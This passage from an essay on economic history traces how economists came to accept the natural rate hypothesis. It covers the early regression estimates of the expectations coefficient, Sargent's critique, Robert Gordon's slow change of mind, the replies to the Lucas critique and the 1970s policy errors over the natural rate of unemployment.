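The old line is exactly right in the first year, which would probably encourage the government, but its error grows every year after that. The 6 in the economist's formula was the natural rate of 5 plus expected inflation of 1, and expected inflation stayed at 1 only because of the old policy. Another hundred years of data from that policy would have given the same line. Nobody could have estimated c from those data either, because expected inflation never changed. If people work out what the government is doing and expect inflation to accelerate, the government needs inflation 2 points above whatever they expect, which no announced policy can deliver.

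Friedman had put much of this into a footnote in 1968, writing that a Phillips curve should be stable for any period in which average inflation is stable, and higher for periods or countries with higher average inflation. American data fit this fairly well. Lucas (1996), in *Nobel Lecture*, shows plots of inflation against unemployment from 1950 to 1994. Each separate period since 1960 shows a clear negative relation, but the two look unrelated over the whole span, and "one needs to keep shifting the curve" to see a tradeoff. Cochrane (2018) writes in *Friedman 1968 at 50* that "the minute policy pushed on it, the correlation turned out not to be structural."

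The critique is narrower than people sometimes assume. According to Johnson (2024), in *Expecting Robert Lucas*, Lucas thought the big statistical models of the time forecast decently and were improving. He objected to using them to predict the effects of a policy nobody had tried. The critique also doesn't establish that a given relation will break, or by how much. That depends on whether people have a reason to change their behaviour, which researchers have to find out case by case.

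### What kind of prediction it was

Cochrane calls Friedman's prediction "audacious" because the correlation Friedman was rejecting had been so strong. Inflation had already begun to rise by the end of 1967, but both sides expected that with unemployment so low. They disagreed about whether inflation would then level off or keep climbing, which depends on whether c is less than 1 or equal to 1. Anyone could have said in advance that a few more years of low unemployment would help settle this.

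The prediction was still looser than it sounds in retrospect. Friedman gave no figure for the natural rate, so if inflation had not risen, he could have said that the rate was lower than people thought. Because he expected full adjustment to take decades, he could also have asked for more time. If inflation had risen and then settled at a higher rate while unemployment held steady, he would have had trouble explaining it away for long, but inflation did not follow that pattern.

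Friedman's more specific forecasts did less well. In October 1966 he wrote in *Newsweek*, "There will be an inflationary recession." Unemployment was no higher in 1967 than in 1966, and did not rise much until 1970. In 1974 he predicted that oil could not stay at $10 a barrel and would fall dramatically within six to nine months. Leeson, who reports both forecasts, also notes that other economists, including Haberler in 1961, had warned of inflation and unemployment rising together. Friedman got the credit partly because his account was the most complete. Even Arthur Okun, who had chaired President Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in 1975 that "the prophetic accuracy of its pessimism has to be admired".

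Friedman had a political and professional interest in the outcome. He had advised Barry Goldwater, the conservative Republican who lost the 1964 presidential election heavily, and he favoured lower taxes and less regulated markets. He had also long argued that economists should judge theories by their predictions, so a successful prediction would support his view of how to do economics. His speech, *The Role of Monetary Policy*, ends with his case for a fixed rule for the money supply. According to *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address*, making that case was the purpose of the whole speech, and he was hardly thinking of the Phillips curve. Lucas also wanted governments to follow stable rules, though his politics were harder to place. Johnson describes him as content with the Keynesian consensus when he left graduate school, and as uneasy about what would replace it once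 it had collapsed.

All this gave Keynesians an easy reason to discount the argument. Leeson reports that many economists at the 1967 conference expected both Friedman and his prediction to be "shot down in flames". But the reasoning from expected inflation to a vertical long-run curve does not depend on supporting Goldwater, and Phelps had published it that August without proposing a fixed money rule.

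## Why did early statistical tests support the failing model?

Friedman and Phelps had argued that the expectations coefficient c is 1, and it seemed that statistics could settle the question. Economists had about twenty years of postwar data and computers that could fit large equations. The best-known early estimates of c fell between about 0.35 and 0.6. The economists who made them concluded between 1969 and 1971 that the long-run tradeoff was real, while inflation was rising much as Friedman had said it would.

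### Measuring what people expect

To estimate c, an economist needs data on wage growth, the scarcity of workers, and expected inflation. Government statistics covered wages and unemployment, but no one regularly recorded what inflation ordinary workers expected. Economists therefore used a proxy, a weighted average of recent years' inflation rates with weights that summed to 1. For example, if inflation was 5 percent last year and 3 percent in the years before, weights of 0.7 on last year and 0.3 on the earlier years give a proxy of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3, or 4.4 percent. Economists then ran a regression, which finds the coefficients that best fit past data, to see how much faster wages had grown for each extra percentage point of the proxy. They took that number as their estimate of c.

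Robert Solow estimated c at about 0.4 in 1969, according to *Robert J. Gordon and the introduction of the natural rate hypothesis* (Goutsmedt and Rubin, 2018). The next estimates came from Robert Gordon, who had been Solow's doctoral student at MIT and had moved to Friedman's university, Chicago. In *The Recent Acceleration of Inflation and Its Lessons for the Future* (1970), Gordon took the weights for the proxy from the bond market. Lenders who expect inflation charge higher interest, so the way interest rates had followed past inflation suggested how people forecast it. About 70 percent of the weight fell on the latest year and the rest on the two years before. Using data from 1951 to 1969, Gordon estimated c at 0.45. On these estimates, the government could hold unemployment at 3.8 percent with inflation steady at a little over 5 percent. Solow, discussing the paper, said that the accelerationist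 idea "gets essentially no support from the data".

The estimate's standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to throw it off, was only about 0.09, so a true value of 1 seemed out of the question. But the equation's misses came in long runs, too high for several quarters and then too low, which makes an estimate look more precise than it is. Two years later, in *Wage-Price Controls and the Shifting Phillips Curve* (1972), Gordon made the same criticism of another team's equation, where the problem was slightly milder.

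Gordon also pointed to 1967 and early 1968, when inflation eased although a broad measure of unemployment, which counted people who had stopped looking for work, stayed at about 5 percent. He thought that if c were 1, inflation should have kept accelerating. Goutsmedt and Rubin point out that this follows only if the natural rate on that measure was above 5 percent, and that nobody knew whether it was.

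A year later, Gordon (1971), in *Inflation in Recession and Recovery*, used a better wage index and data through 1970, and the estimate of c rose to 0.6. To test this estimate, he fixed c at values from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, and compared how well the equation fitted. Values from 0.3 to 0.9 passed the test at the 5 percent level. He could reject a value of 1 even at the 1 percent level, though he admitted that 0.6 was imprecise.

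Other results in the same paper look more worrying now than they probably did then. Forcing c to equal 1 raised the sum of squared errors by only about 12 percent. The estimate of c also depended heavily on how Gordon measured expected inflation, ranging from 0.22 to 0.77 across the eight measures he tried. He got the highest figure by estimating the weights on past inflation within the wage equation. The lowest came from the only measure not built from past inflation, the journalist J. A. Livingston's survey of forecasts by about fifty business economists.

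### Three years of bad forecasts

At the start of 1969, most professional forecasters expected inflation to fall as the economy slowed. Output growth fell from 5.6 percent over 1968 to 1.7 percent over 1969, but inflation in the private economy outside farming rose from 3.6 to 4.5 percent. Gordon attributed the forecasting error mainly to productivity. Based on past patterns, output per hour should have grown about 1 percent in 1969, but it fell by about 0.5 percent. That raised the labour cost per unit of output, and firms needed so many workers for what they produced that unemployment did not rise.

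From the third quarter of 1969 to the end of 1970, the official unemployment rate rose by more than half. In the first year of every earlier postwar recession, inflation had been lower than in the year before, but this time it edged up from 4.3 to 4.7 percent, as Gordon reported in *Prices in 1970*. By the fourth quarter of 1970, the equations he had published that spring put inflation 2 percentage points too low. Both the wage and price equations were too low, even when Gordon gave each one the actual path of the other variable. The wage equation was about 1 point too low in the second half of the year, and the price equation was about 1 point too low from the spring on.

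Gordon's 1971 model fit 1970 inflation well, but he had built it after seeing that year's data. Its estimate of inflation for the first half of 1971 was 3.9 percent, but the actual rate was 4.65 percent. In 1972 Gordon called inflation equations the "Achilles' heel" of many forecasting models and wrote that the acceleration of inflation in the late 1960s was "explained only after it had occurred".

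A forecaster whose c is too low will keep underpredicting inflation as it builds up, so these misses should count as evidence for Friedman and Phelps, but the evidence was ambiguous. Gordon found that a version of his 1970 model fitted only to data from 1951 to 1963 would have overpredicted inflation in 1966–69 by about 1 point a year, given the actual unemployment and productivity figures. The high inflation also had a credible explanation that left c well below 1.

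### Perry and the changing labour force

George Perry, an economist at the Brookings Institution, thought the problem lay in the unemployment rate. In *Changing Labor Markets and Inflation*, Perry (1970) argued that 4 percent unemployment now meant a tighter labour market than it had in the mid-1950s. Men aged 25 to 64 had fallen from 56 percent of the labour force in 1955 to 48 percent in 1969. Women and young people made up more of the labour force, and their unemployment rates had risen relative to those of the men. Employers could therefore have great difficulty finding experienced men even when the overall unemployment rate was much the same as before.

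The official unemployment rate counts every unemployed person equally. In Gordon's example, a man who can fill a forty-hour job at $4 an hour counts the same as a teenager who typically works fifteen hours at $1.50, though the man would earn $160 a week and the teenager $22.50. Perry weighted the unemployed by the usual hours and wages of their age and sex group. He also added an index of dispersion, which measures how unevenly unemployment is spread across these groups. When it is spread very unevenly, firms bid against each other for the scarce workers because the plentiful ones cannot easily replace them.

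With these measures, Perry estimated that 4 percent unemployment now went with 4.5 percent inflation, up from 2.8 percent in the mid-1950s. Most of the change came from the widening gap between the groups' unemployment rates, and less came directly from changes in the groups' sizes. Schultze soon offered more evidence for such a shift in *Has the Phillips Curve Shifted?* (1971). Perry estimated c at 0.35. The formula for steady inflation then gives 1 / (1 − 0.35), or about 1.5, so he expected a tighter labour market to raise inflation in the long run by 1.5 times its first effect, and no further.

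Perry also proposed a fair test of the accelerationists' view. If c were 1, his equation, which put c at 0.35, should have fallen further behind actual wages as inflation continued. Instead, it fitted 1966 to 1968 well and overpredicted wage growth in 1969 by 0.9 points. Adding 1969 to the sample lowered his estimate of c to 0.27. He called these findings tentative and said that events in 1971 might change them.

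The weak point was the dispersion index, which rose every year from 1961 to 1969. Inflation rose over most of the same years, and a regression can hardly separate the effects of two variables that rise together. Gordon found that dispersion appeared to have a strong effect on wages, nearly five times its standard error, when c was set at 0.4, but almost none when c was set at 1. The data through 1970 were compatible with both values, so Perry's equation could track wages even if its c was much too low.

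Perry was probably right that the labour market had changed. His explanation concerns d, the pressure on inflation from a given unemployment rate, and could be true for any value of c. Economists who accepted the natural rate hypothesis later incorporated his explanation by saying that the natural rate had risen. In his 1978 textbook, Gordon put the natural rate at 4.2 percent in 1953 and 5.6 percent in 1976, and attributed the rise to changes in the labour force. In 1970, though, Perry's and Friedman's accounts looked like competing explanations, and anyone who preferred Perry's could blame the bad forecasts on a poor measure of unemployment.

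### The estimate climbs

A simple exercise in Gordon's 1972 paper weakened the case for a low c more than any single forecast had. He estimated the same wage equation on samples that all began in 1954 but ended in different years. The best-fitting c was 0.4 with data to the end of 1966 and almost 0.8 with data to the end of 1970. With the longer sample, he could not reject any value from 0.4 to 1.0, so the true value might now be 1.

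A coefficient that nearly doubles when four years are added to a thirteen-year sample is a sign that something is wrong with the equation. Gordon argued that inflation had varied too little before 1966 for its full effect on wages to show up. He wrote that any model of American wages and prices estimated on data ending before about 1968 "should be considered obsolete" until someone re-estimated it.

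Gordon also considered whether c was rising. At 1 or 2 percent, workers and firms may mostly ignore inflation when they sign a contract. At 5 percent, unions start to demand clauses that raise pay automatically with the price index. He estimated a version of the equation in which c grows with expected inflation until it reaches 1, which it did at an inflation rate of 7 to 8 percent. This version fitted slightly better than one with a fixed c, but not by enough to choose between them. If it was right, the low estimates had been roughly correct for the years of low inflation but would have badly misled policymakers at higher rates.

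Gordon (1977) re-estimated the 1971 wage equation with newer data. Goutsmedt and Rubin report that he found c was close to 1 and that Perry's dispersion index no longer had a significant effect. Government statisticians had also revised the older figures, and Gordon called it ironic that the hypothesis was "vindicated by the revisions in the official data". By then he had been writing models with c equal to 1 for two years. In 2011, Gordon remembered the coefficient as reaching 1 by 1972, but the 1972 paper says there was no evidence of a value that high.

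### Sargent's objection

Thomas Sargent argued in a 1971 note that the tests could not answer the question. He objected to the rule that the weights on past inflation sum to 1, which assumes that if inflation has been 1 point higher for some time, people expect it to stay 1 point higher. That is a sensible forecast only when changes in inflation tend to last.

For much of American history, bursts of inflation did not last. Consumer prices rose 6.5 percent over 1951, during the Korean War, but only 1.4 percent over 1952, so anyone who expected the 1951 rate to continue would have been wrong by about 5 percentage points. People who knew this pattern would have expected much less inflation after a burst than the proxy based on past inflation indicated.

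Suppose, for example, that c is truly 1, that inflation averages zero, and that 40 percent of any rise or fall in inflation typically remains a year later. The best forecast of this year's inflation is then 0.4 times last year's, and everyone uses it. Unemployment is at the natural rate on average, so d averages zero. An economist who does not know how people forecast assumes they expect last year's inflation to repeat, which puts a weight of 1 on last year's inflation.

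| Last year's inflation, used as the proxy (%) | What people expect (%) | Average inflation this year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |

Inflation rises by the full amount that people expect, because c is 1. But the economist cannot see the middle column. When the proxy rises by 5 points, inflation rises by 2, so the economist estimates c as 2/5, or 0.4, and rejects the natural rate hypothesis, even though it is true in this example. The example sets average inflation at zero only for convenience. If inflation averaged 2 percent, people would forecast 1.2 plus 0.4 times last year's rate, and the estimate would still be 0.4.

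In general, the regression finds a product of two numbers:

estimate = c × v

The share of last year's inflation that people expect to continue is v. An estimate of 0.4 could mean that c is 1 and v is 0.4, c is 0.4 and v is 1, or c is 0.8 and v is 0.5. Data on wages and past prices can't distinguish between these cases. By making the weights sum to 1, the economist assumes that v is 1 and attributes the estimate's whole shortfall from 1 to c.

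Suppose the central bank stops bringing inflation back down, so that a rise in inflation usually lasts. People notice and start to expect last year's rate to continue. The middle and last columns of the table both become 0, 5 and 10. The economist runs the same regression, gets 1, and concludes that the natural rate hypothesis is correct after all. But wages respond to expected inflation exactly as before, and only the way people forecast has changed. A sample that mixes calm years with persistent inflation would give an estimate in between, which could explain why Gordon's estimate climbed as he added the late 1960s.

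Cogley and Sargent (2002), in *Evolving Post-World War II U.S. Inflation Dynamics*, think this is roughly what happened. In their account, Solow and James Tobin's test was valid only if changes in inflation were permanent on average. American inflation did not behave that way until the 1970s, and just when it seems to have started, the test began to accept the hypothesis it had been rejecting. Longer records also fit the argument. Gordon assembled American data back to 1892 and estimated how much of past inflation carried over into current inflation. The coefficients summed to 0.40 for 1892 to 1929, 0.60 for 1929 to 1953, and 1.06 for 1954 to 1980.

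Like the model they were meant to check, the tests assumed that people keep forming their expectations in the same way whatever the government does. They used one fixed rule to estimate expected inflation from past inflation, in both calm and inflationary years. Lucas soon developed this weakness into his general critique. Gordon's range of 0.3 to 0.9 allowed for chance variation in the data but not for the rule being wrong, so a longer run of calm years would only have narrowed the range around the wrong number.

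The agreement between studies was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Solow, Gordon and Perry used different wage equations and different measures of the labour market, and all found c well below 1. But each used past inflation to represent expected inflation, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Rejecting the rejections

Sargent had shown that the early estimates were not evidence against the natural rate hypothesis, but not that the hypothesis was true. Economists would also estimate 0.4 if c were 0.4 and people expected last year's inflation to repeat. After 1971, the fair conclusion was that these regressions had not established the value of c.

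The objection does not apply to one early result. The Livingston survey recorded forecasts directly, so Gordon did not have to guess at v when he used it, and it gave the lowest estimate of c of all. In the mid-1970s Solow still preferred survey data, partly because surveys contradicted the claim that expectations had fully adjusted. The result supports a low c, but not strongly. Livingston's panel was made up of business economists, who do not bargain over wages, and it had underestimated inflation for long stretches. The survey also explained wages less well than the bond-market proxy did. If the panel's forecasts were only a rough guide to what workers expected, the regression would have pushed the estimate of c towards zero.

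The later estimates near 1 are more informative than the earlier low ones. People don't normally expect a rise in inflation to grow larger, so v is unlikely to be much above 1. If v is at most 1 and the product of c and v is 1, then c is at least 1. But v could exceed 1 if inflation has been accelerating and people expect it to accelerate further. The estimates also don't explain why past inflation matters. Gordon came to think that much of the effect comes from multi-year contracts and delays in passing on costs, not from expectations. If he is right, the estimates of the late 1970s are good evidence that the United States had no lasting tradeoff to exploit in that decade, but weaker evidence for Friedman's account of how workers are fooled.

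Economists kept using the faulty test long after Sargent's note. Cogley and Sargent list studies from the 1990s that depend on it, and report that the Federal Reserve's own large model included the same assumption. John Taylor warned in 1998 that this could become dangerous because inflation had become less persistent again. The test might soon give a value below 1, and central bankers might again think they had found a tradeoff they could use.

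## Which economists changed their minds, and how fast?

In 1978, ten years after Friedman's address appeared in print, two new American textbooks by economists close to the Keynesian tradition taught that there is no long-run tradeoff between inflation and unemployment. Robert Gordon, who wrote one of them, had rejected Friedman's claim in 1970 and again in 1971. He published on wages and prices almost every year between then and 1978, so historians can follow his change of mind closely. Goutsmedt and Rubin found that the change was slower and less tidy than Gordon later remembered.

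### Robert Gordon, 1970 to 1978

Gordon's early estimates of the expectations coefficient c shaped his advice. President Nixon's economists wanted to slow the economy temporarily to reduce inflation, then return to full employment. If there is a long-run tradeoff, this plan is pointless, because inflation goes back up once unemployment returns to its old level. Using his model, Gordon calculated that the slowdown had taken about 1 point off inflation and cost about $100 billion in lost output. He thought the government should go straight to about 4 percent unemployment, stay there, and accept inflation of about 5 percent.

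Later in 1971 he began listing reasons why his estimate of c might be too low, including three-year union contracts and the low inflation of the 1950s and early 1960s. He still believed in a long-run tradeoff, but he cautioned policymakers about pushing unemployment below the natural rate.

His 1972 equation, in which c rises with inflation until it reaches 1, was a compromise. It implied that a government can raise employment lastingly by accepting moderate inflation, but that this tradeoff disappears when inflation is above a little over 7 percent. He took the idea from a similar proposal that Otto Eckstein and Roger Brinner made in a study for Congress that year.

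The compromise also fit the Great Depression, which is hard to explain if c is always 1. With c at 1, unemployment above the natural rate lowers inflation further every year, so prices should eventually fall faster and faster. American unemployment stayed above 8.5 percent from 1930 to 1941, but Gordon pointed out that prices did not keep falling faster.

Gordon then stopped using the model. In 1973 he still called the evidence for the natural rate hypothesis inconclusive. In 1975 he published papers in which c is 1 at every rate of inflation, without giving a new estimate or a reason for dropping the compromise. He did not report an estimate close to 1 until 1977. His textbook, published the next year, complained that "For too long in the 1960s, economists preached that there was a trade-off", though he had defended one himself as late as 1971.

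Gordon adopted the vertical curve two years before his own estimates supported it, but this was a smaller change than it sounds. American inflation passed the 7 percent threshold during 1973, so by then the compromise model also put c at 1, and the simpler equation gave the same answer about current policy. His use of the vertical curve in the textbook is harder to defend. He applied it to episodes as far back as the First World War, including the mid-1950s and the late 1960s, when inflation was well below 7 percent and his own 1972 model implied a tradeoff.

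### Why he moved, and what he kept

Goutsmedt and Rubin think the rising estimates of c mattered most. Sargent's objection to the early tests probably helped too. Neither explains why Gordon changed his mind when he did, and the two historians suspect that Friedman influenced him personally. Gordon had gone to Chicago in 1968 and joined Friedman's workshop on money and banking. In his textbook he thanked Friedman, whose views had "seemed outrageous" to him on arrival but "remarkably sensible when I left five years later". The book's short biography of Friedman is 119 lines long, compared with 93 for Keynes. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits the timing. The historians also suggest that Gordon liked the simplicity of a single vertical curve, which is easier to teach than one that changes slope.

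He also had to give up fewer of his views than one might expect. His target for unemployment rose from about 4 percent to 5.5 percent, but he still wanted the government to act when unemployment was above the target, and he rejected Friedman's fixed rule for the money supply. He argued that long contracts make inflation slow to respond, so a government can reduce unemployment after a recession without an immediate rise in prices. For the same reason, using a recession to reduce inflation means losing a great deal of output. In a simulation he published in 1977, the government keeps output 6.2 percent below potential. Inflation falls to 2 percent only in 1986, and the country loses more than $1 trillion of output.

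In *Postwar Macroeconomics* by Gordon, Okun and Stein (1980), Gordon traced most shifts in economic opinion to events. He thought opinion had moved towards Friedman's monetarist school until 1973, when oil and food shocks reversed the shift. But the natural rate hypothesis kept gaining support after 1973. Economists could treat it as separate from the rest of Friedman's programme, which probably made it much easier for Keynesians to accept.

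When Gordon dropped the compromise, he gave up a useful distinction between two ways in which past inflation affects wages. People use past inflation to forecast future inflation, and institutions such as union contracts adapt to it. Institutions adapt only when inflation is high enough to justify the effort, so low unemployment need not make inflation accelerate in a country where prices have been stable for years. Goutsmedt and Rubin argue that economists who remembered this would have been less surprised by the low inflation of the 2010s. They also say that no argument or evidence ever refuted the 1972 model.

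In Gordon's papers from the time, the doubts came first, followed by the compromise model and the new belief, and the estimate that supported the belief came last. His 2011 history also leaves most of this out. In it, he misdates the decisive estimate to 1972, recalls that Sargent's point settled the matter, and mentions the compromise model only in a footnote. Anyone relying on this account would think that the evidence came before the change of mind.

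### Who else accepted it?

Few of the leading older Keynesians went as far as Gordon. Franco Modigliani of MIT and his co-author Lucas Papademos introduced the term "noninflationary rate of unemployment" in 1975, and Gordon took this to mean that even Modigliani had implicitly converted. But Modigliani had not fully accepted the claim that usually went with the term. In the same paper, he and Papademos said they preferred a long-run curve that slopes downward and becomes vertical only at 4 percent unemployment, and he defended a similar view at a conference in 1978.

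Robert Solow, in an essay he seems to have written in 1974, sided with George Perry, who explained inflation by changes in the labour force. James Tobin continued to defend a tradeoff at low inflation. In the other textbook of 1978, Rudiger Dornbusch and Stanley Fischer of MIT accepted the vertical long-run curve but explained the short-run curve by the slow adjustment of wages and prices. Gordon's first edition instead used Friedman's explanation that workers misjudge prices. Unlike Gordon, Dornbusch and Fischer also discussed a possible long-run tradeoff.

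The table gives the positions that these economists took in print, as Goutsmedt and Rubin report them.

| Year | Economist | Position on a long-run tradeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Solow | Exists, but is worse than the short-run tradeoff |
| 1970–71 | Gordon | Exists |
| 1972 | Tobin | Exists |
| 1972 | Eckstein and Brinner | Leaned towards the natural rate hypothesis |
| 1972 | Gordon | Exists only below about 7 percent inflation |
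| 1973 | Solow, Perry | Exists |
| 1975 | Modigliani and Papademos | Exists until unemployment is down to 4 percent |
| 1975 | Gordon | Does not exist (assumed) |
| 1977 | Gordon | Does not exist (estimated) |
| 1978 | Gordon's textbook | Does not exist |
| 1978 | Dornbusch and Fischer's textbook | Does not exist, though they discuss the case for one |

The economists who switched completely were fairly young. Gordon had finished his doctorate in 1967 and Fischer in 1969, while Tobin, Solow and Modigliani had been leading figures for years. But this is a short list of well-known Americans who wrote about the question, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the profession. Some studies still rejected the natural rate hypothesis in 1974.

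### The replies to the Lucas critique

Economists could accept that c is 1 without accepting Robert Lucas's broader argument that estimated relations break when policy changes. In *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2019) describe a long series of replies to this argument. They reject the account, now given by many economists, that it put an immediate end to the Keynesian models. The Keynesians mostly accepted the logic but asked whether the effect was large enough to matter.

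Modigliani said he had no objection in principle to Lucas's critique. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud complained that Lucas's small examples "showed no more than a possibility". Lucas and Sargent themselves wrote in 1979 that whether a model's relations survive a change of policy is an empirical question. But the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. When Fischer wrote that nobody had demonstrated the critique's importance, Lucas answered in a 1981 letter that there was a "mountain of evidence". Fischer replied that these were "examples, not empirical demonstrations".

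Younger Keynesians ran their own tests. Alan Blinder estimated how inflation depends on its past values, reasoning that the coefficients should change if people had changed how they forecast. His 1988 version, using data from 1955 to 1987, found no statistically significant change. Olivier Blanchard took the Phillips curve from a large commercial forecasting model and re-estimated it, adding the years after 1978 one at a time. The Federal Reserve had changed its methods sharply in October 1979, but the coefficients barely moved through 1982. The relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did change, much as Lucas would have predicted.

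Gordon and Stephen King found in 1982 that money supply growth had followed a different pattern since 1967, but their inflation equation showed no break. They concluded that the sacrifice ratio (the output lost for each point taken off inflation) would be about as high as past data implied. Later studies found that the output lost in the disinflation of the early 1980s was roughly what economists had estimated in the late 1970s.

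The Keynesians also had a rival explanation for their bad forecasts. Eckstein fed seven kinds of shock into his model of the American economy, including changes in monetary policy, farm prices and the value of the dollar. Only the rise in oil prices reproduced the high inflation and unemployment of the years up to 1974. Lawrence Klein got a similar result from his own model by adding food and fuel prices.

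These replies are reasonably strong on the early 1980s but weaker on the years when the old model failed. Gordon's estimate of c nearly doubled when he added four years of data, the kind of drift Lucas warned about. By 1979 most Keynesians had dealt with this by setting c at or near 1 and adding oil prices, and the repaired equation held up fairly well. A test like Blinder's can also miss a real change if the data are noisy, and Cogley and Sargent later concluded that the persistence of inflation had changed. Bennett McCallum objected in 1984 that people change their behaviour only if they believe the new policy will last. If they doubted the Federal Reserve, a stable Phillips curve is no evidence against Lucas. That is fair, but it makes Lucas's critique much harder to test, because its defenders can explain any stable relation by saying that nobody believed the policy.

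The replies also came slowly. Economists had been discussing Lucas's paper since 1973, but Blinder did not publish the first Keynesian test until 1979. Goutsmedt and colleagues suggest that Keynesians answered when the critique began to threaten their influence on policy. By 1977 the critique had come up in the House of Representatives and in the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Does a field have to wait for funerals?

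The natural rate hypothesis went from Friedman's address to the textbooks in ten years, and Tobin, Solow, Perry and Modigliani were all still publishing then. Gordon changed his mind in about four years. This makes the hypothesis a poor example of the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it.

The best-known test of the saying comes from biomedical research. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens to a field after an eminent scientist dies. They identified 452 leading American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used software that groups papers by topic to find 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields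 whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a star scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, which offset the collaborators' decline after five years. Most of the extra papers came from people who had not worked in the subfield before. These papers cited the dead scientist's work less and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had deliberately kept others out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on grant panels and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous name.

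This is good evidence that eminent people can hold back new work in their fields, but it differs from what Planck described because the newcomers seldom overturned what the field believed. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept a revolutionary theory, and they warn against applying their own results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. In any case, economists in the 1970s could hardly ignore the challenge, because the government published new inflation figures every month.

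Another way to look for changes of mind is to survey economists, which researchers have done repeatedly since 1976. In the latest survey, *Consensus Among Economists 2020*, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez sent 46 statements to about 8,100 members of the American Economic Association and got 1,770 replies. One statement was that the economy tends towards a natural rate of unemployment in the long run, and another was that lower unemployment raises inflation in the short run. They count a consensus as strong when at least two-thirds of respondents agree (or disagree) and two statistical measures show that the answers are not evenly spread. Of the statements repeated from earlier surveys, more met this standard in this survey than in 1990, 2000 or 2011.

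But each survey uses a new sample of economists, so agreement can grow because people changed their minds or because younger economists replaced older ones. The second survey was in 1990, so the series also misses most of the years in which economists came to accept the natural rate hypothesis.

Agreement in a survey may also reveal little about what people do in their work. Binder (2021), in *Central Bank Communication and Disagreement about the Natural Rate Hypothesis*, reports that only about half of professional forecasters say they use the natural rate when they forecast. In another survey, *Why do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1998), labour and public finance economists gave best estimates that matched the published research on average, but they were more confident in them than their disagreements justified. Gordon was similarly overconfident in 1971 when he rejected a c of 1.

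Policymakers revise their views partly in response to the inflation they have lived through. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, examined 7,350 votes at 659 meetings of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee between 1951 and 2014. For each member, they calculated the inflation forecast a person would make from the inflation of that member's lifetime, giving more weight to recent years. Members of different ages at the same meeting therefore get slightly different forecasts, even though they all have the same official data.

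The gaps are typically only about 0.1 percentage points, but they go with noticeable differences in voting. A forecast 0.1 points higher raises the chance that a member dissents for tighter policy by about 1.2 percentage points, from a base of about 4 percent. It lowers the chance of a dissent for looser policy by about 0.8 points, from a base of 2.4 percent. The most extreme case is Henry Wallich, who lived through the German hyperinflation as a child and joined the Federal Reserve's board in 1974. He dissented 26 times by the researchers' count, 24 of them for tighter policy. Malmendier and colleagues account for him separately, and their main result does not depend on him.

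When Federal Open Market Committee members forecast inflation for Congress, they put a weight of about 37 percent on the forecast implied by their own experience, even though the Federal Reserve's staff gave them a professional forecast. Dissents are rare, and people who lived through high inflation may simply dislike it more, but that would not easily explain why their forecasts differ too. So experts who know the whole historical record still seem to give extra weight to the part they lived through. In the late 1970s the youngest members had the highest experience-based forecasts, because high inflation made up more of their lives. From the mid-1980s, their forecasts also fell faster than those of older members as inflation stayed low.

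## Why did policy lag behind what economists had learned?

In the 1969 *Economic Report of the President*, the Council of Economic Advisers still described low unemployment and stable prices as goals to balance against each other. A year later President Nixon's new Council wrote that a slack economy pulls inflation down, and that "inflations have seldom ended without a temporary rise in unemployment". Romer and Romer think this is when the government's economists accepted the natural rate framework. They date a similar change at the Federal Reserve to the end of 1968, when members of its policy committee began to discuss expected inflation, which they had hardly mentioned for most of the decade.

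Officials were therefore ahead of many professors. Gordon still defended a long-run tradeoff in 1971. In *Commentary*, his reply to Romer and Romer, Sargent recalls heated arguments at the universities of Pennsylvania and Minnesota, where older colleagues who worked on policy doubted the natural rate hypothesis well into the 1970s.

Yet inflation was about twice as high in 1979 as in 1969. To use the new framework, officials needed to know the natural rate of unemployment and how far inflation would fall for each point of unemployment above it, and for much of the 1970s they were badly wrong about both.

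### A natural rate of 4 percent

The table gives estimates from the *Economic Reports*, as Romer and Romer collected them.

| Year of Report | Unemployment rate that officials thought sustainable (%) |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 |
| 1970 | 3.8 |
| 1971 | 4 or somewhat higher |
| 1974 | Perhaps 4.9 |
| 1977 | 4.9, perhaps closer to 5.5 |
| 1979 | Not much below 6 |
| 1983 | 6 to 7 |

Part of the increase reflected real changes in the labour force. The Council calculated in 1977 that changes in its age and sex makeup had by themselves raised the old figure of 4 percent to 4.9 percent. But 4 percent was probably too low from the start, judging by later estimates.

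The low figure made disinflation look easy. In 1970 the Council projected that keeping output about 2 percent below potential for three years would lower inflation by about 3 percentage points. In March 1971 the Federal Reserve's staff told the policy committee that unemployment could fall to 4 percent by the end of 1972 while inflation also fell considerably. Herbert Stein, a member of Nixon's Council and later its chairman, afterwards called the belief in 4 percent "the most serious error of the Nixon CEA".

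Suppose the natural rate is 6 percent, but officials believe it is 4 and hold unemployment at 5. As a rule of thumb, Romer and Romer assume that each point of unemployment above the natural rate lowers inflation by half a point a year. Officials think unemployment is a point above the natural rate, so they forecast that inflation will fall by half a point a year. In fact unemployment is a point below the natural rate, and inflation rises by half a point a year. After three years, inflation is 3 points higher than they forecast.

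When inflation doesn't fall even though unemployment is above the estimated natural rate, officials can conclude that the natural rate is higher than they thought, or that slack no longer lowers inflation. If unemployment has stayed close to 5 percent, they have little evidence to choose between the two.

### The belief that slack did not work

Arthur Burns, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in February 1970, concluded that economic slack no longer held down wages and prices. In June 1971 he told the policy committee that "the old rules were no longer working". In earlier downturns prices and then wages had fallen, but now wages were rising faster while unemployment went up. He thought the growth of public sector unions and welfare might be responsible, and he doubted that even much higher unemployment would slow wages appreciably.

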